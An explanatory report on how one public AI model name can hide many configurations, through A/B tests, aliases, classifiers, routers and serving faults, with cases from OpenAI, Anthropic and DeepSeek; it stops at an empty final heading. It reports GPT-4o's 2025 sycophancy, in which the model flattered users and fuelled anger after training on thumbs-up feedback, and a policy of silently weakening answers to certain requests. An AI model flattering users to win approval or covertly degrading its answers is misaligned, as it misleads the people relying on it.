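# Different AI Systems Behind One Model Name: A/B Tests, Regional Versions and Account-Level Rules

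## What stands behind a model's public name

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a small piece of text. Its behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on servers and sell access without giving users a copy. The user picks a model's name from a menu or writes it in code, and receives answers over the network.

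A model's public name is the name under which a provider advertises, offers or bills it. A configuration produces the answer: the weights, the numerical precision at which chips run them, the provider's standing instructions, the amount of reasoning allowed, the tools, and the filters and routing rules around the model. One public name can cover several configurations at once. In ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant, "GPT-6" means GPT-6 Sol at most thinking levels and GPT-6 Astra at the level labelled Pro, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. In the menu, Sol is "shown as GPT-6, not Sol", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*.

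Many people outside the company rely on a model's public name when making decisions. A hospital may buy access because of a published test result, or an insurer may use it to price a risk. These relying parties, who also include researchers, evaluators and regulators, need to know whether the configuration in the published claim is the one that responds to requests.

### The path of a request

Suppose two colleagues select the same model name and type the same question at the same moment. Providers arrange the steps between prompt and answer differently and rarely publish the full arrangement, so the order here is only typical.

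The provider's servers look up the user's plan, any permissions set by an employer, how much of an allowance the user has spent, and sometimes an estimate of the user's age. Any of these can change the answer. Members of a company workspace can use only the models currently enabled in it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*. OpenAI states that a subscriber on the $200 plan who exhausts the weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro moves automatically to an older model. For users it believes are under 18, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol to avoid romantic roleplay and added system-level protections, according to its *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026).

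The servers also record whether the request came through an app, an API (the interface through which other software calls the model) or another company's cloud platform. This route, called the surface, can determine which version of a model answers. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, tuned for everyday conversation, into the Chat part of ChatGPT. It kept the old version, under the same name, in Work and Codex, its products for longer tasks and for programming.

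Experiment assignment comes next. Companies try out product changes with A/B tests, which randomly give groups of users different configurations and compare the results. Each configuration in the comparison is an arm. "Randomly" has a particular meaning here, which Statsig's *How Evaluation Works*, the documentation of a commercial experimentation tool, sets out. The software combines the user's identifier with a salt, a string unique to the rule in question. It passes the result through SHA-256, a function that turns any text into a large number that looks random but never changes for the same text, and keeps the remainder after division by 10,000:

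b = SHA256(salt, user ID) mod 10,000

A test on 2% of users could then include everyone whose bucket number b is below 200. Each user stays in the same bucket throughout the test, so asking again does not reveal the other arm. A new test uses a new salt, which reshuffles users among the buckets. If the software hashes an organisation's identifier instead of a person's, all colleagues share an arm. Otherwise our two colleagues, on identical plans in the same office, can get different configurations for weeks, and neither can detect the difference from their own account.

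The provider's software then assembles the model's input. It places a system prompt before the question, with standing instructions on tone, tools and topics to avoid, and may add stored memories or files. A developer who calls the model through the API usually writes the system prompt, while an app user gets the provider's. The model may therefore receive two rather different texts even though the colleagues typed the same words.

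A classifier, a separate system that labels a request or an answer and can trigger an intervention, may inspect that text. Anthropic describes its safety classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect requests for restricted tasks and harmful outputs. On its Claude Fable models, they run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including search results and connected files, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. One colleague's request can therefore trigger a classifier because of material that neither colleague typed, and the app will then show a notice and pass the request to a less capable model, called a fallback. The classifiers can also differ depending on where people use the model. When Anthropic updated its biology classifier on 6 August 2026, its own apps and API got the new version before the cloud platforms of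 Amazon, Google and Microsoft. System prompts, classifiers and permissions make up the policy layer, the rules that a provider applies around the weights and can vary by account.

A router selects which model weights process a request and how long the model can reason. The user's menu choice often determines both, but OpenAI notes that ChatGPT Business can automatically start extra reasoning while the user has "Instant" selected. The configuration can therefore also depend on the question.

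The selected weights may run on different kinds of hardware. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, in September 2025 the company was serving Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and holding them to "strict equivalence standards". But different chips and their software round numbers slightly differently, and when two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding can change which one appears. Routing may also be "sticky". At Anthropic, follow-up messages tended to return to the server that had handled the first, so one user could stay on a faulty server for a whole conversation while another was never routed to it.

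Last, an output classifier may check the answer as it forms and stop it midstream.

Even if each of these steps had the same result for both colleagues, their answers would probably differ, because the software normally draws each token at random from the probabilities that the model assigns. Two different answers are therefore weak evidence of two configurations. Outsiders need many samples and a statistical test to detect differences between configurations, which is a large part of why they are hard to see.

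### Names that move and names that stay

The model behind a name can also change over time. A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model's weights, and an alias is a name that the provider can point to a new snapshot without any change by the user. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists gpt-5.6 as an API alias that routes requests to gpt-5.6-sol. It also has entries for new snapshots behind another alias, chat-latest, on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026.

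You can't tell from the form of a model name whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. In Anthropic's API, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that the company dropped dates from its names with the 4.6 generation and made the undated name the fixed version. Before that, Anthropic moved its aliases to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of a release, and recommended dated names for products that needed consistent behaviour. A developer who learned the old rule would mistake the new names for aliases.

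The system behind a model name can change even when the name stays the same. Anthropic promises not to update "the weights or configuration" behind an existing name, but it uses "configuration" in a narrow sense, because it also says that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic can change. It says these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. OpenAI logged comparable changes in early 2026. In February it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster in the API without changing the weights, and in March it fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 took in images, which might improve some answers about images. Results from image-understanding tests run between GPT-5.4's release on 5 March and the fix on 13 March therefore describe a version of the system that OpenAI no longer serves.

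Public sources do not always show which system a model name or plan delivered on a given day. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* listed GPT-6 Luna as the model for the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan. By early December, another OpenAI page listed GPT-5.6 Luna for those plans. Readers cannot tell from the two pages whether OpenAI changed the model or one of the pages was wrong.

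### A notation for what a user gets

A little notation keeps these dependencies apart. Write

c = F(n; a, l, t, r)

where c is the configuration that answers, n is the public name, a is the account (with its plan, permissions and experiment arms), l is the place (the country and the surface), t is the time and r is the request. The answer y is then a random draw from P_c(y | r), the probabilities that configuration c gives to possible answers. Two users who choose the same n are sure of the same c only if F takes the same value in both of their contexts.

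There is a precedent for this in research on open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and host. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied the market in which many companies sell access to the same open-weight models. They used traffic from the last quarter of 2025 through AI Ping, a service that measures and routes calls, and 23 companies in their sample offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. They define what a customer buys as a "service object", S = (v, p, π, W, C, L, R, t): the model variant, the provider, the protocol, the length of text it accepts, the price, the speed, the reliability and the time. They conclude that the model name is "not a sufficient operational unit". They measured mainly prices, speeds and error behaviour, and do not claim to show that the answers differed in quality. Because they compare sellers, their tuple also leaves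 out the account and the request, which explain much of the variation within a single provider.

The notation also shows what a safety test covers. An evaluator works from some account a₀, at some place l₀ and time t₀, with a list of requests R₀, and so observes only the configurations

T = {F(n; a₀, l₀, t₀, r) : r in R₀}.

A published result covers only the configurations in T. Extending it to everything under the model's name assumes that the configurations outside T behave the same way in the respect tested. That assumption is often reasonable. For example, a change that only makes a model faster is unlikely to affect whether it will explain how to culture a pathogen. In other cases there is a specific reason to doubt it. When OpenAI introduced the new chat version of GPT-5.6 Sol, it reported that answers with at least one factual error were 68% less common than with an older model, on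 an internal set of financial, medical and legal prompts. That figure was meant only for the version in Chat, but Codex offers a different version under the same name, so a reader could mistakenly apply the figure to both.

An average failure rate can hide a configuration that fails often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 98% of users get a configuration that fails a safety test 1% of the time, and 2% get one that fails 20% of the time. The failure rate across all users is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20% = 1.38%, which is close to the better configuration's 1%. But because assignment is stable, the same 2% of users face the 20% rate every day.

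### Disclosed variation, undisclosed variation and substitution

Complaints about "a different model under the same name" tend to run together three cases that call for different responses.

Variation is disclosed when the provider tells people what differs and for whom. For example, OpenAI's help pages explain which plan gets which model. Labelling a fallback to another model is also disclosure.

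Undisclosed variation within the provider's stated terms is harder to spot. The terms or documentation allow for a difference, but nobody tells users when it affects them. Examples include an A/B test that the terms permit and a classifier update covered by Anthropic's general notice that serving infrastructure can change. A general notice like this gives users less information than notice of an actual change.

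Substitution means serving a different model from the one named, without telling the user. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines it formally. The provider advertises a model M_spec, whose answers to each prompt x follow a distribution P_spec(y | x), and the answers the user receives follow P_actual(y | x). The provider is honest if the two distributions are equal across the prompts a user would send, and substitution has occurred if they differ for some prompt. The definition doesn't depend on the provider's intent, and it counts quantised versions of the model, whose weights are stored in fewer bits to save memory, as substitutes.

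Cai and colleagues treat a quantised copy as a different model. A customer who paid for full precision would surely agree, but a provider that promised only a model name could call quantisation a detail of how it serves the model. The answer depends on what the provider promised under that name. A statistical test can show that P_actual and P_spec differ, but not whether the terms allowed the difference or whether the provider had announced it.

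Whether a practice is disclosed also depends on who is asking and when. Claude Fable 5 was a borderline case in June 2026. Anthropic had written in the model's system card, its published report on tests, risks and safeguards, that it would detect requests about developing frontier language models and "limit effectiveness" without notifying the user. The software developer Simon Willison described this policy as "tucked away". Anyone who had read the card knew about the policy, but a researcher who received a weakened answer was not told that it had been applied. After protests, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that such requests would visibly fall back to another model from then on, which disclosed the practice to the people it affects.

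### Ordinary reasons for variation

Most of this variation has ordinary causes. Safety is the reason for the classifiers and the stricter treatment of teenagers. Laws and contracts can also require a customer to keep data processing inside a certain territory. For this, OpenAI offers "inference residency", which runs the computation in a chosen region, but not every model supports every region. GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, does not support it in the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI specifies that this limit depends on where the computation runs, not where the user is.

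Capacity is a more contested reason. When the servers for one variant are full, a provider can send requests to a less busy variant. Cai and colleagues say this may be benign in intent but breaches the implicit contract if it is not disclosed. Anthropic stated in 2025 that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Cost is another reason, since smaller and quantised models need less memory and computation. The model that OpenAI gives to free users, with unlimited everyday text chats, is the fastest and cheapest of its family.

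Companies also release features to a fraction of accounts at a time, partly to catch faults before they reach everyone, and run experiments to learn what people will use or pay for. When Anthropic's pricing page suddenly listed Claude Code, its programming tool, as not included in the $20 plan, the company's head of growth, Amol Avasare, said the change was a small test on about 2% of new signups, Willison reported. That test concerned what the plan included, not which model weights were used, but companies can vary either by sorting accounts into test groups in the same way.

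## Updates, A/B tests and serving faults

### Aliases in practice

Between May 2024 and April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek pointed the API name deepseek-chat at at least ten models in turn, according to its *Change Log* (2026). Two of the changes came a week apart. Some developers whose software used the name probably never noticed, but the changes could be large. When DeepSeek moved the name from V3 to V3-0324 in March 2025, the score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 39.6 to 59.4. Concern about such drift dates back to at least 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared versions of GPT-4 released three months apart and found marked changes on several tasks.

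Most changes to the model behind a name are upgrades, which benefit people who only want good answers. But they cause problems for people who tested or tuned something against the old model. A developer may have spent weeks adjusting prompts to suit it, and a researcher may have published results under a name that now refers to a different model.

The name deepseek-v4-flash referred to three models in under five months. The first, in April 2026, was a preview. On 31 July DeepSeek replaced it with a retrained version in the API but left the models in its app and website unchanged. On 10 September it retired the retrained version and began "temporarily" routing the name to V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture. The model also depended on the host, since the cloud platform CloudBase kept the preview under the same name until 27 September, according to its *Notice on the Offline of DeepSeek-V4-Flash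 Preview Model*.

A date in a model's name makes such changes visible. When DeepSeek replaced the preview of its larger model, V4 Pro, with a finished version in August 2026, it kept the name deepseek-v4-pro. NVIDIA (2026), which also hosts the model, lists the new version as DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, linked to a reseller's page because he found no obvious announcement from DeepSeek itself. DeepSeek's log entry is dated the next day, so any delay in announcing the change was short. A customer who called only deepseek-v4-pro would have had to read that log to learn of the change.

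### DeepSeek's cancelled redirection

DeepSeek (2026) announced that from 04:00 UTC on 14 September 2026 it would send all deepseek-v4-pro requests to a smaller model, V4.1 Flash, at Flash's prices, until a new V4.1 Pro was ready. It dropped the plan "in response to user demand" before it took effect and kept V4 Pro running at the old price, though some reports leave this out. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, DeepSeek announced the redirection on 9 September, postponed it the next day to the 14th, and had cancelled it by the 11th. DeepSeek's log shows no revival of the plan in entries up to 13 November. Only the old V4 Flash names redirect to V4.1 Flash.

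The plan would have counted as disclosed variation, since DeepSeek named the replacement, the date and the price. Customers would also have saved money. Off-peak, a million output tokens cost 4 yuan from Flash and 13.5 yuan from V4 Pro. DeepSeek argued that V4.1 Flash was better, and most of its published scores support this. On DeepSWE, a programming test, V4.1 Flash scored 74.2 and V4 Pro 62.7.

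But V4.1 Flash did worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions written by experts. V4 Pro scored 42.7 without tools, and V4.1 Flash scored 36.8, or 39.1 on the text-only questions. A customer who used V4 Pro mainly for its knowledge might well have got worse answers after the change. V4.1 Flash did better on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce security flaws in real software, scoring 88.1 against 83.3. A security team would welcome that improvement, but it also means that a risk assessment of V4 Pro doesn't necessarily hold for everything served under its name.

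DeepSeek put the cancellation in the log entry dated 10 September, but its English news post of the same date still describes the original plan. Someone who found only the news post would wrongly conclude that V4 Pro requests had gone to Flash since the 14th.

### How an A/B test runs

An update eventually reaches everyone who uses the model name, whereas an A/B test keeps users on different configurations until the provider ends the test.

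In an invented example, a provider wants to know whether its users would like a system prompt that asks for shorter answers. The team makes everyone on a paid plan eligible for the test. Software hashes each eligible account's identifier into one of 10,000 buckets, as in the Statsig method. Buckets 0 to 199 get a prompt asking for short answers, and buckets 200 to 399 get one asking for very short answers. Buckets 400 to 599 keep the current prompt as the control arm. The remaining 94% of accounts also keep the current prompt, but the team leaves them out of the comparison.

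Keeping each user in one arm matters for the statistics. Some effects, such as a habit of asking the model for advice, take days to build up, and a user who switched arms would carry them into the other arm.

Then the team needs a metric. Suppose it picks the share of users who come back within a week, p. The estimated effect is the difference between the two arms, d = p_B − p_A, and its standard error, a measure of how far chance alone would move it, is

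SE = √( p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B )

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of users in the arms. By convention, analysts treat a difference of more than about twice SE as real. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ by that standard, each arm needs roughly

n ≈ 16 p(1 − p) / δ²

users. To detect a rise in the return rate from 40% to 41%, that comes to about 38,000 people per arm, which a large provider can find in an afternoon.

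Detecting rare harms takes far more people. If a new configuration doubled the rate of a dangerous kind of answer from 1 user in 10,000 to 2, a test would need about 240,000 people per arm to detect the change, by the same formula. Someone would also have to count those answers. A small test can therefore show reliably which configuration is more popular but reveal almost nothing about a harm this rare.

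If the metric improves and nothing else the team tracks gets worse, the provider usually rolls out the new configuration in stages until it is the default for everyone, under the same model name.

Large products run many tests at once, which multiplies the number of configurations. Four simultaneous tests with three arms each, all using their own salts to assign users, give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 configurations. If every user takes part in every test and the arms are equal in size, a million users divide into groups of about 12,300. A provider can reduce the number of configurations by limiting each account to one test at a time. If one arm of each test is the existing product, that leaves 1 + 4 × 2 = 9 configurations, but each test has fewer users and takes longer.

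When test arms are small, some combinations are very rare. Suppose each of the four tests has an arm that takes 2% of users. The share of users in all four of those arms is 0.02⁴, or 16 in 100 million. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so about 80 of them would have had that combination. That is too few people to learn much about a configuration, and an outsider would need well over a hundred accounts to be fairly sure of getting at least one in a particular 2% arm.

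Providers rarely describe the arms of a live test, so outsiders tend to learn about them from people who reverse-engineer the software. In March 2026 the developer ramoz (2026) complained in *Please do not A/B test my workflow* about a test in Claude Code's plan mode, where the tool outlines its approach before writing any code. According to *Anthropic Is Silently A/B Testing Claude Code's Plan Mode on Paying Users*, an article on a productivity website, the test had four arms called null, trim, cut and cap, which progressively shortened the plan. The article is a second-hand source, and the developer later removed these details from the original post. If it is right, two customers paying $200 a month could get plans of quite different lengths with no explanation.

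A provider's public pages don't reliably show which arm of a test a user is in, either. In April 2026, Willison did not believe Avasare's figure of 2% for the test that removed Claude Code from Anthropic's $20 plan, because everyone he had talked to saw the new price table. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic had also rewritten its support page, but that existing subscribers could still use the tool. Avasare's figure and Willison's observation could both be right if Anthropic restricted a few new accounts but changed the public pages for everybody. The pages would then have described a plan that most subscribers did not have.

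### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of an A/B test misleading a provider comes from OpenAI. In the year after GPT-4o launched in ChatGPT in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness without changing its name. The April 2025 update made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them to act on impulse.

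The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. After a model's initial training, OpenAI improves it by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new signal and the other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

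OpenAI put the candidate model through automated evaluations, safety tests and hands-on trials by expert testers, then ran an A/B test with a small number of users. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Users seemed to like the new model, but this was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI had also partly trained the model to earn thumbs-up. Any bias in that feedback affected the training and the test in the same direction.

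Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh these impressions against good numbers, and it gave more weight to the numbers. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI maintains that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. The Decoder, summarising reporting by the *New York Times*, says the team responsible for the model's tone called the candidate too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. It also says the candidate, labelled HH internally, had won the A/B tests because users returned more often.

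If the *Times* reporting is accurate, the test correctly identified the version that brought people back. Flattery is one way to do that, so including more users in the test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday it added corrective instructions to the system prompt, and on Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. So in less than a week "GPT-4o" referred to the old version, the update, and the update with a corrective prompt. During the rollout and the rollback, different users had different versions at the same time. Users had little chance of working this out, because OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and had not actively announced it.

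Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results look good. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional "alpha" phase for users who want to try new versions early. In its first statement, it had already admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It also promised to announce updates to ChatGPT's models, including subtle ones, along with their known limitations, but it made no such promise about the A/B tests that come before an update.

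### Faults that reached only some users

Unlike OpenAI's deliberate update, the differences that Claude users saw in August and September 2025 were accidental. They came from three overlapping faults in Anthropic's servers.

The first was a routing error. Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could handle a million tokens at a time, and from 5 August some ordinary, short requests were sent to those servers by mistake and got worse answers. Anthropic put the share at 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised the share sharply, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The share peaked at 0.18% for customers using the model through Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

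Sticky routing, which keeps a conversation on the same server, spread the fault unevenly across users. Anthropic's post-mortem does not give the reason for routing this way, but a common one is that the server may have saved its earlier work on the conversation and can reuse it. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 people each send 50 messages in one conversation, and 0.8% of the messages, 400 in all, go to the wrong server. If the router chose a server afresh for each message, about 330 people would get at least one bad answer, and most of them would get only one. If it always kept a conversation on the server where it started, 8 people would get 50 bad answers each and the other 992 would get none. Those 8 would report that the model had become much worse, but the people around them would be unable to reproduce the problem.

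The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on the Google-designed chips that ran Anthropic's own API. It occasionally gave a high probability to a token that didn't belong in the answer. Some people who wrote in English got a Thai greeting in the middle of a reply, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault lasted until 28 August for two Opus models and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

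The third fault affected how the software chose tokens. To avoid nonsense, Anthropic's software discards the least likely tokens and draws from the rest, which typically cover 99% or 99.9% of the total probability. A large model is spread over many chips, which must coordinate to find the most likely tokens. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens first, and the software sometimes dropped the most likely token. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote this part of the software and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. The removal exposed a different bug that the workaround had hidden, in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens.

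The approximate method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together). The quality of one person's answer could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at the time, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed this bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

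Anthropic took weeks to find these faults. Its benchmarks did not detect the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so they often could not examine the failures. Each fault also had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Because a test could pass on one server while another was failing, Anthropic afterwards began running quality checks continuously on the systems that serve real users.

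### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

In early March 2026, users of Claude Code began reporting that the tool had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The model weights and the API were fine this time.

| Dates in 2026 | Change in Claude Code | Who could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort of medium instead of high | Users who kept the default |
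| 26 March to 10 April | A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | Users who resumed a session after more than an hour |
| 16 to 20 April | A limit on the length of messages, in the system prompt | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic made the first change because the model sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the screen seemed frozen. It told users about the change in a dialog box and made the effort setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium effort. Telling users about the new default was therefore not enough to undo its effect. Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

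The second change was meant to save money for people who returned to an old session. The software was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once after an hour's pause, but a bug made it do so on every later turn as well. Claude therefore kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Anthropic believes the bug also used up people's allowances faster than they expected, because every request needed fresh processing.

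Anthropic's engineers had trouble reproducing the bug because an internal test of message queuing was running at the same time, and because a separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. They took more than a week to confirm the cause, and for a while the company had lost track of which configurations contained the fault.

The third change was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested it internally for weeks and found no harm. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the prompt one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The instruction caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, much as OpenAI's harmless-looking changes to GPT-4o had.

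Between 26 March and 7 April, a user could have had the lower effort, the bug, both or neither, depending on a menu setting and how long a break they took. From 10 to 16 April, none of the three was active. This helps explain why the reports contradicted one another.

One user, Stella Laurenzo, had analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from reading code before changing it to editing straight away. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), her findings fit Anthropic's three causes closely, though Anthropic's account does not confirm all of them. Other complaints remain unresolved. A Reddit user reported that the length instructions were still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. Others objected that Claude Code hands parts of a task to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often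 than they expect, and that only the detailed logs show it. These handoffs may matter more than a 3% drop to someone who has selected Opus and leaves the tool running overnight.

LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticises Anthropic for taking seven weeks to explain, while users assumed the problem was their own. This is a little harsh, because the company had announced the first change and did not yet understand the second. But it knew in early March that users were complaining, and if it had said it was investigating, many people would not have had to search for faults in their own work.

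### Whether to tell users about experiments

Providers have good reasons for not telling users about a running test. People who know they have a new version look for differences, and some will like or dislike it simply because it is new. Asking for volunteers avoids secrecy but attracts enthusiasts, whose reactions may differ from those of other users. Most tests are also trivial, and if providers announced every change in the wording of a button, people would soon ignore the notices, including those about important changes.

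Trying a change on 2% of users is also safer than giving it to all of them at once, which is often the alternative, because a fault does less harm if it reaches fewer people. After the Claude Code complaints, Anthropic promised more gradual rollouts and "soak periods" before changes take full effect. But a gradual rollout keeps two configurations under one name for longer, so releasing changes more carefully means giving up some consistency between users.

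The opposing case is that a change in a language model is harder to notice than, say, a moved button in an ordinary program. A model's answers vary anyway, so a user in a worse test arm may blame poor answers on the prompt, the task or bad luck. Commenters on ramoz's complaint added that a company studying whether Claude Code helps its programmers can't tell whether a poor result comes from the tool or from the arm its accounts were assigned to. The arms would roughly average out in a large study with many separate accounts, but not in a study of one firm, whose accounts may all share an arm.

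The objection is stronger when the stakes are higher. If an employer uses a model to screen job applications, two equally good candidates could be treated differently because the accounts that processed them were in different arms of a test, and neither the employer nor the candidates would know. A test may also serve the provider's interests more than the user's. A shorter plan or lower reasoning effort saves the provider money, and a metric such as return visits measures what the provider gains, which may differ from what the user wanted. Providers can also use the word "experiment" too loosely. When a researcher found a hidden tracker in Claude Code in July 2026, Anthropic called it an experiment, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026).

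The risk of biasing results justifies less secrecy than providers practise. Patients in a drug trial agree to take part without knowing whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. A provider could similarly tell users that it tests changes to the model's answers, let professional customers opt out, and publish the versions it compared and the dates once the test is over. Opt-outs would make the remaining sample somewhat less representative. Publishing afterwards would not affect the results, although a provider might still worry about revealing its plans to competitors.

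The case for not announcing a change is even weaker when the change reaches everyone. One commenter quoted by InfoQ asked Anthropic to "at least tell users when the system prompt has changed", since its published benchmarks had used an older one. In its post-mortem, Anthropic promised broader tests for every change to Claude Code's prompt, better tools for reviewing those changes internally, and an account on X where it would explain product decisions. It did not promise to notify the public each time the prompt changes.

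## Classifiers that reroute a request or weaken the answer

Which system answers a request can depend on the request's content, as well as on the date (because of updates) and the account (because of A/B tests). Two messages that one person sends a minute apart under the same model name may therefore go to different models.

### Routers for difficulty and cost

Much of this routing exists to save money. Many questions that people ask a chatbot are easy, and a small model answers them about as well as a large one at a fraction of the price. To save money this way, a router has to estimate what a request needs before any model has answered it. In a basic design, the router predicts q(r), the probability that the small model will handle request r well, and sends r to the large model whenever q(r) is below a threshold θ. If a share s of requests goes to the large model, the average cost of a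 request is

C = C_router + s · C_large + (1 − s) · C_small

Suppose the large model costs 10 cents per request, the small one costs 1 cent, and the router costs almost nothing. Sending 20% of requests to the large model brings the average cost to 2.8 cents. If the provider lowers θ until only 10% go there, the average falls to 1.9 cents. The name in the menu stays the same, and only the requests close to the threshold get a different model. Some of those will be harder than they look, such as a six-word question about whether two medicines are safe together.

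OpenAI made a router the default in ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. The router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the conversation's difficulty, the tools it needed and phrases such as "think hard about this". The router failed for part of launch day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result, although the models had not changed. In December 2025 OpenAI stopped routing free users to the reasoning model automatically, though they could still select it.

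A router can also switch models based on how much a customer has already used. In May 2026 a customer of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, kept selecting GPT-5.5, but each time Cursor displayed a message about a switch to Composer 2, its own model. The customer took this for a bug. A reply in the forum thread *Switched to Composer 2 after reaching API limit on every request* explained that the customer had used up the plan's allowance for premium models on 13 May. Since then, all the customer's requests, between 80 and 420 a day, had run on a fast version of Composer 2. The reply called this expected behaviour but admitted the message was confusing.

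### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

In September 2025 OpenAI began routing requests for safety reasons as well. Early that month it had announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI argued that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently because they work through the context before answering.

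Many subscribers learned of the change only when it affected their own conversations later that month. Some paid for ChatGPT largely to keep GPT-4o, whose warmth they preferred, and found that an emotional message could get an answer in a noticeably different voice. They complained that ChatGPT switched models without a notice in the conversation, that mild remarks triggered the switch, and that adults couldn't turn it off. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that OpenAI was testing a safety router that worked message by message and switched models only temporarily. ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked, but users who didn't suspect a switch had no reason to ask.

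Almost any classifier that looks for something rare will also flag mild remarks. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. If a classifier caught 95% of those users and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else (both rates are invented), it would flag 0.14% of all users correctly and 1.00% wrongly. Seven out of eight people whose conversations it rerouted would be in no such danger. With hundreds of millions of users, the correctly flagged group would still include several hundred thousand people a week. A provider could reasonably accept many unnecessary switches to reach them, but it also has reason to tell people about a switch, since most of those affected did nothing to cause it.

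In early October 2025, OpenAI began sending these messages to GPT-5 Instant instead of the slower reasoning model, after updating Instant to recognise distress. In February 2026, it removed GPT-4o, the model that had caused most of the dispute, from ChatGPT, so users could no longer be moved away from it.

Users still report unexpected switches in ChatGPT, though for other reasons. In 2026 a user complained on OpenAI's forum, in *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, that every answer came from GPT-5.4 even though they had manually selected GPT-5.5. The user's exported data listed a default model and a "resolved" model, and the two differed on every message. ChatGPT had labelled each answer with the older model's name but hadn't explained the switch. A possible explanation appears in another thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, where a reply that seems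 to come from OpenAI's staff states that "account activity" can temporarily limit access to some models, even for paying subscribers. The reply gives no details of the checks. A provider may want to keep such checks secret so that people who abuse the service can't work around them, but this leaves an innocent subscriber with nothing to correct or appeal against.

### Claude Fable 5's visible fallback

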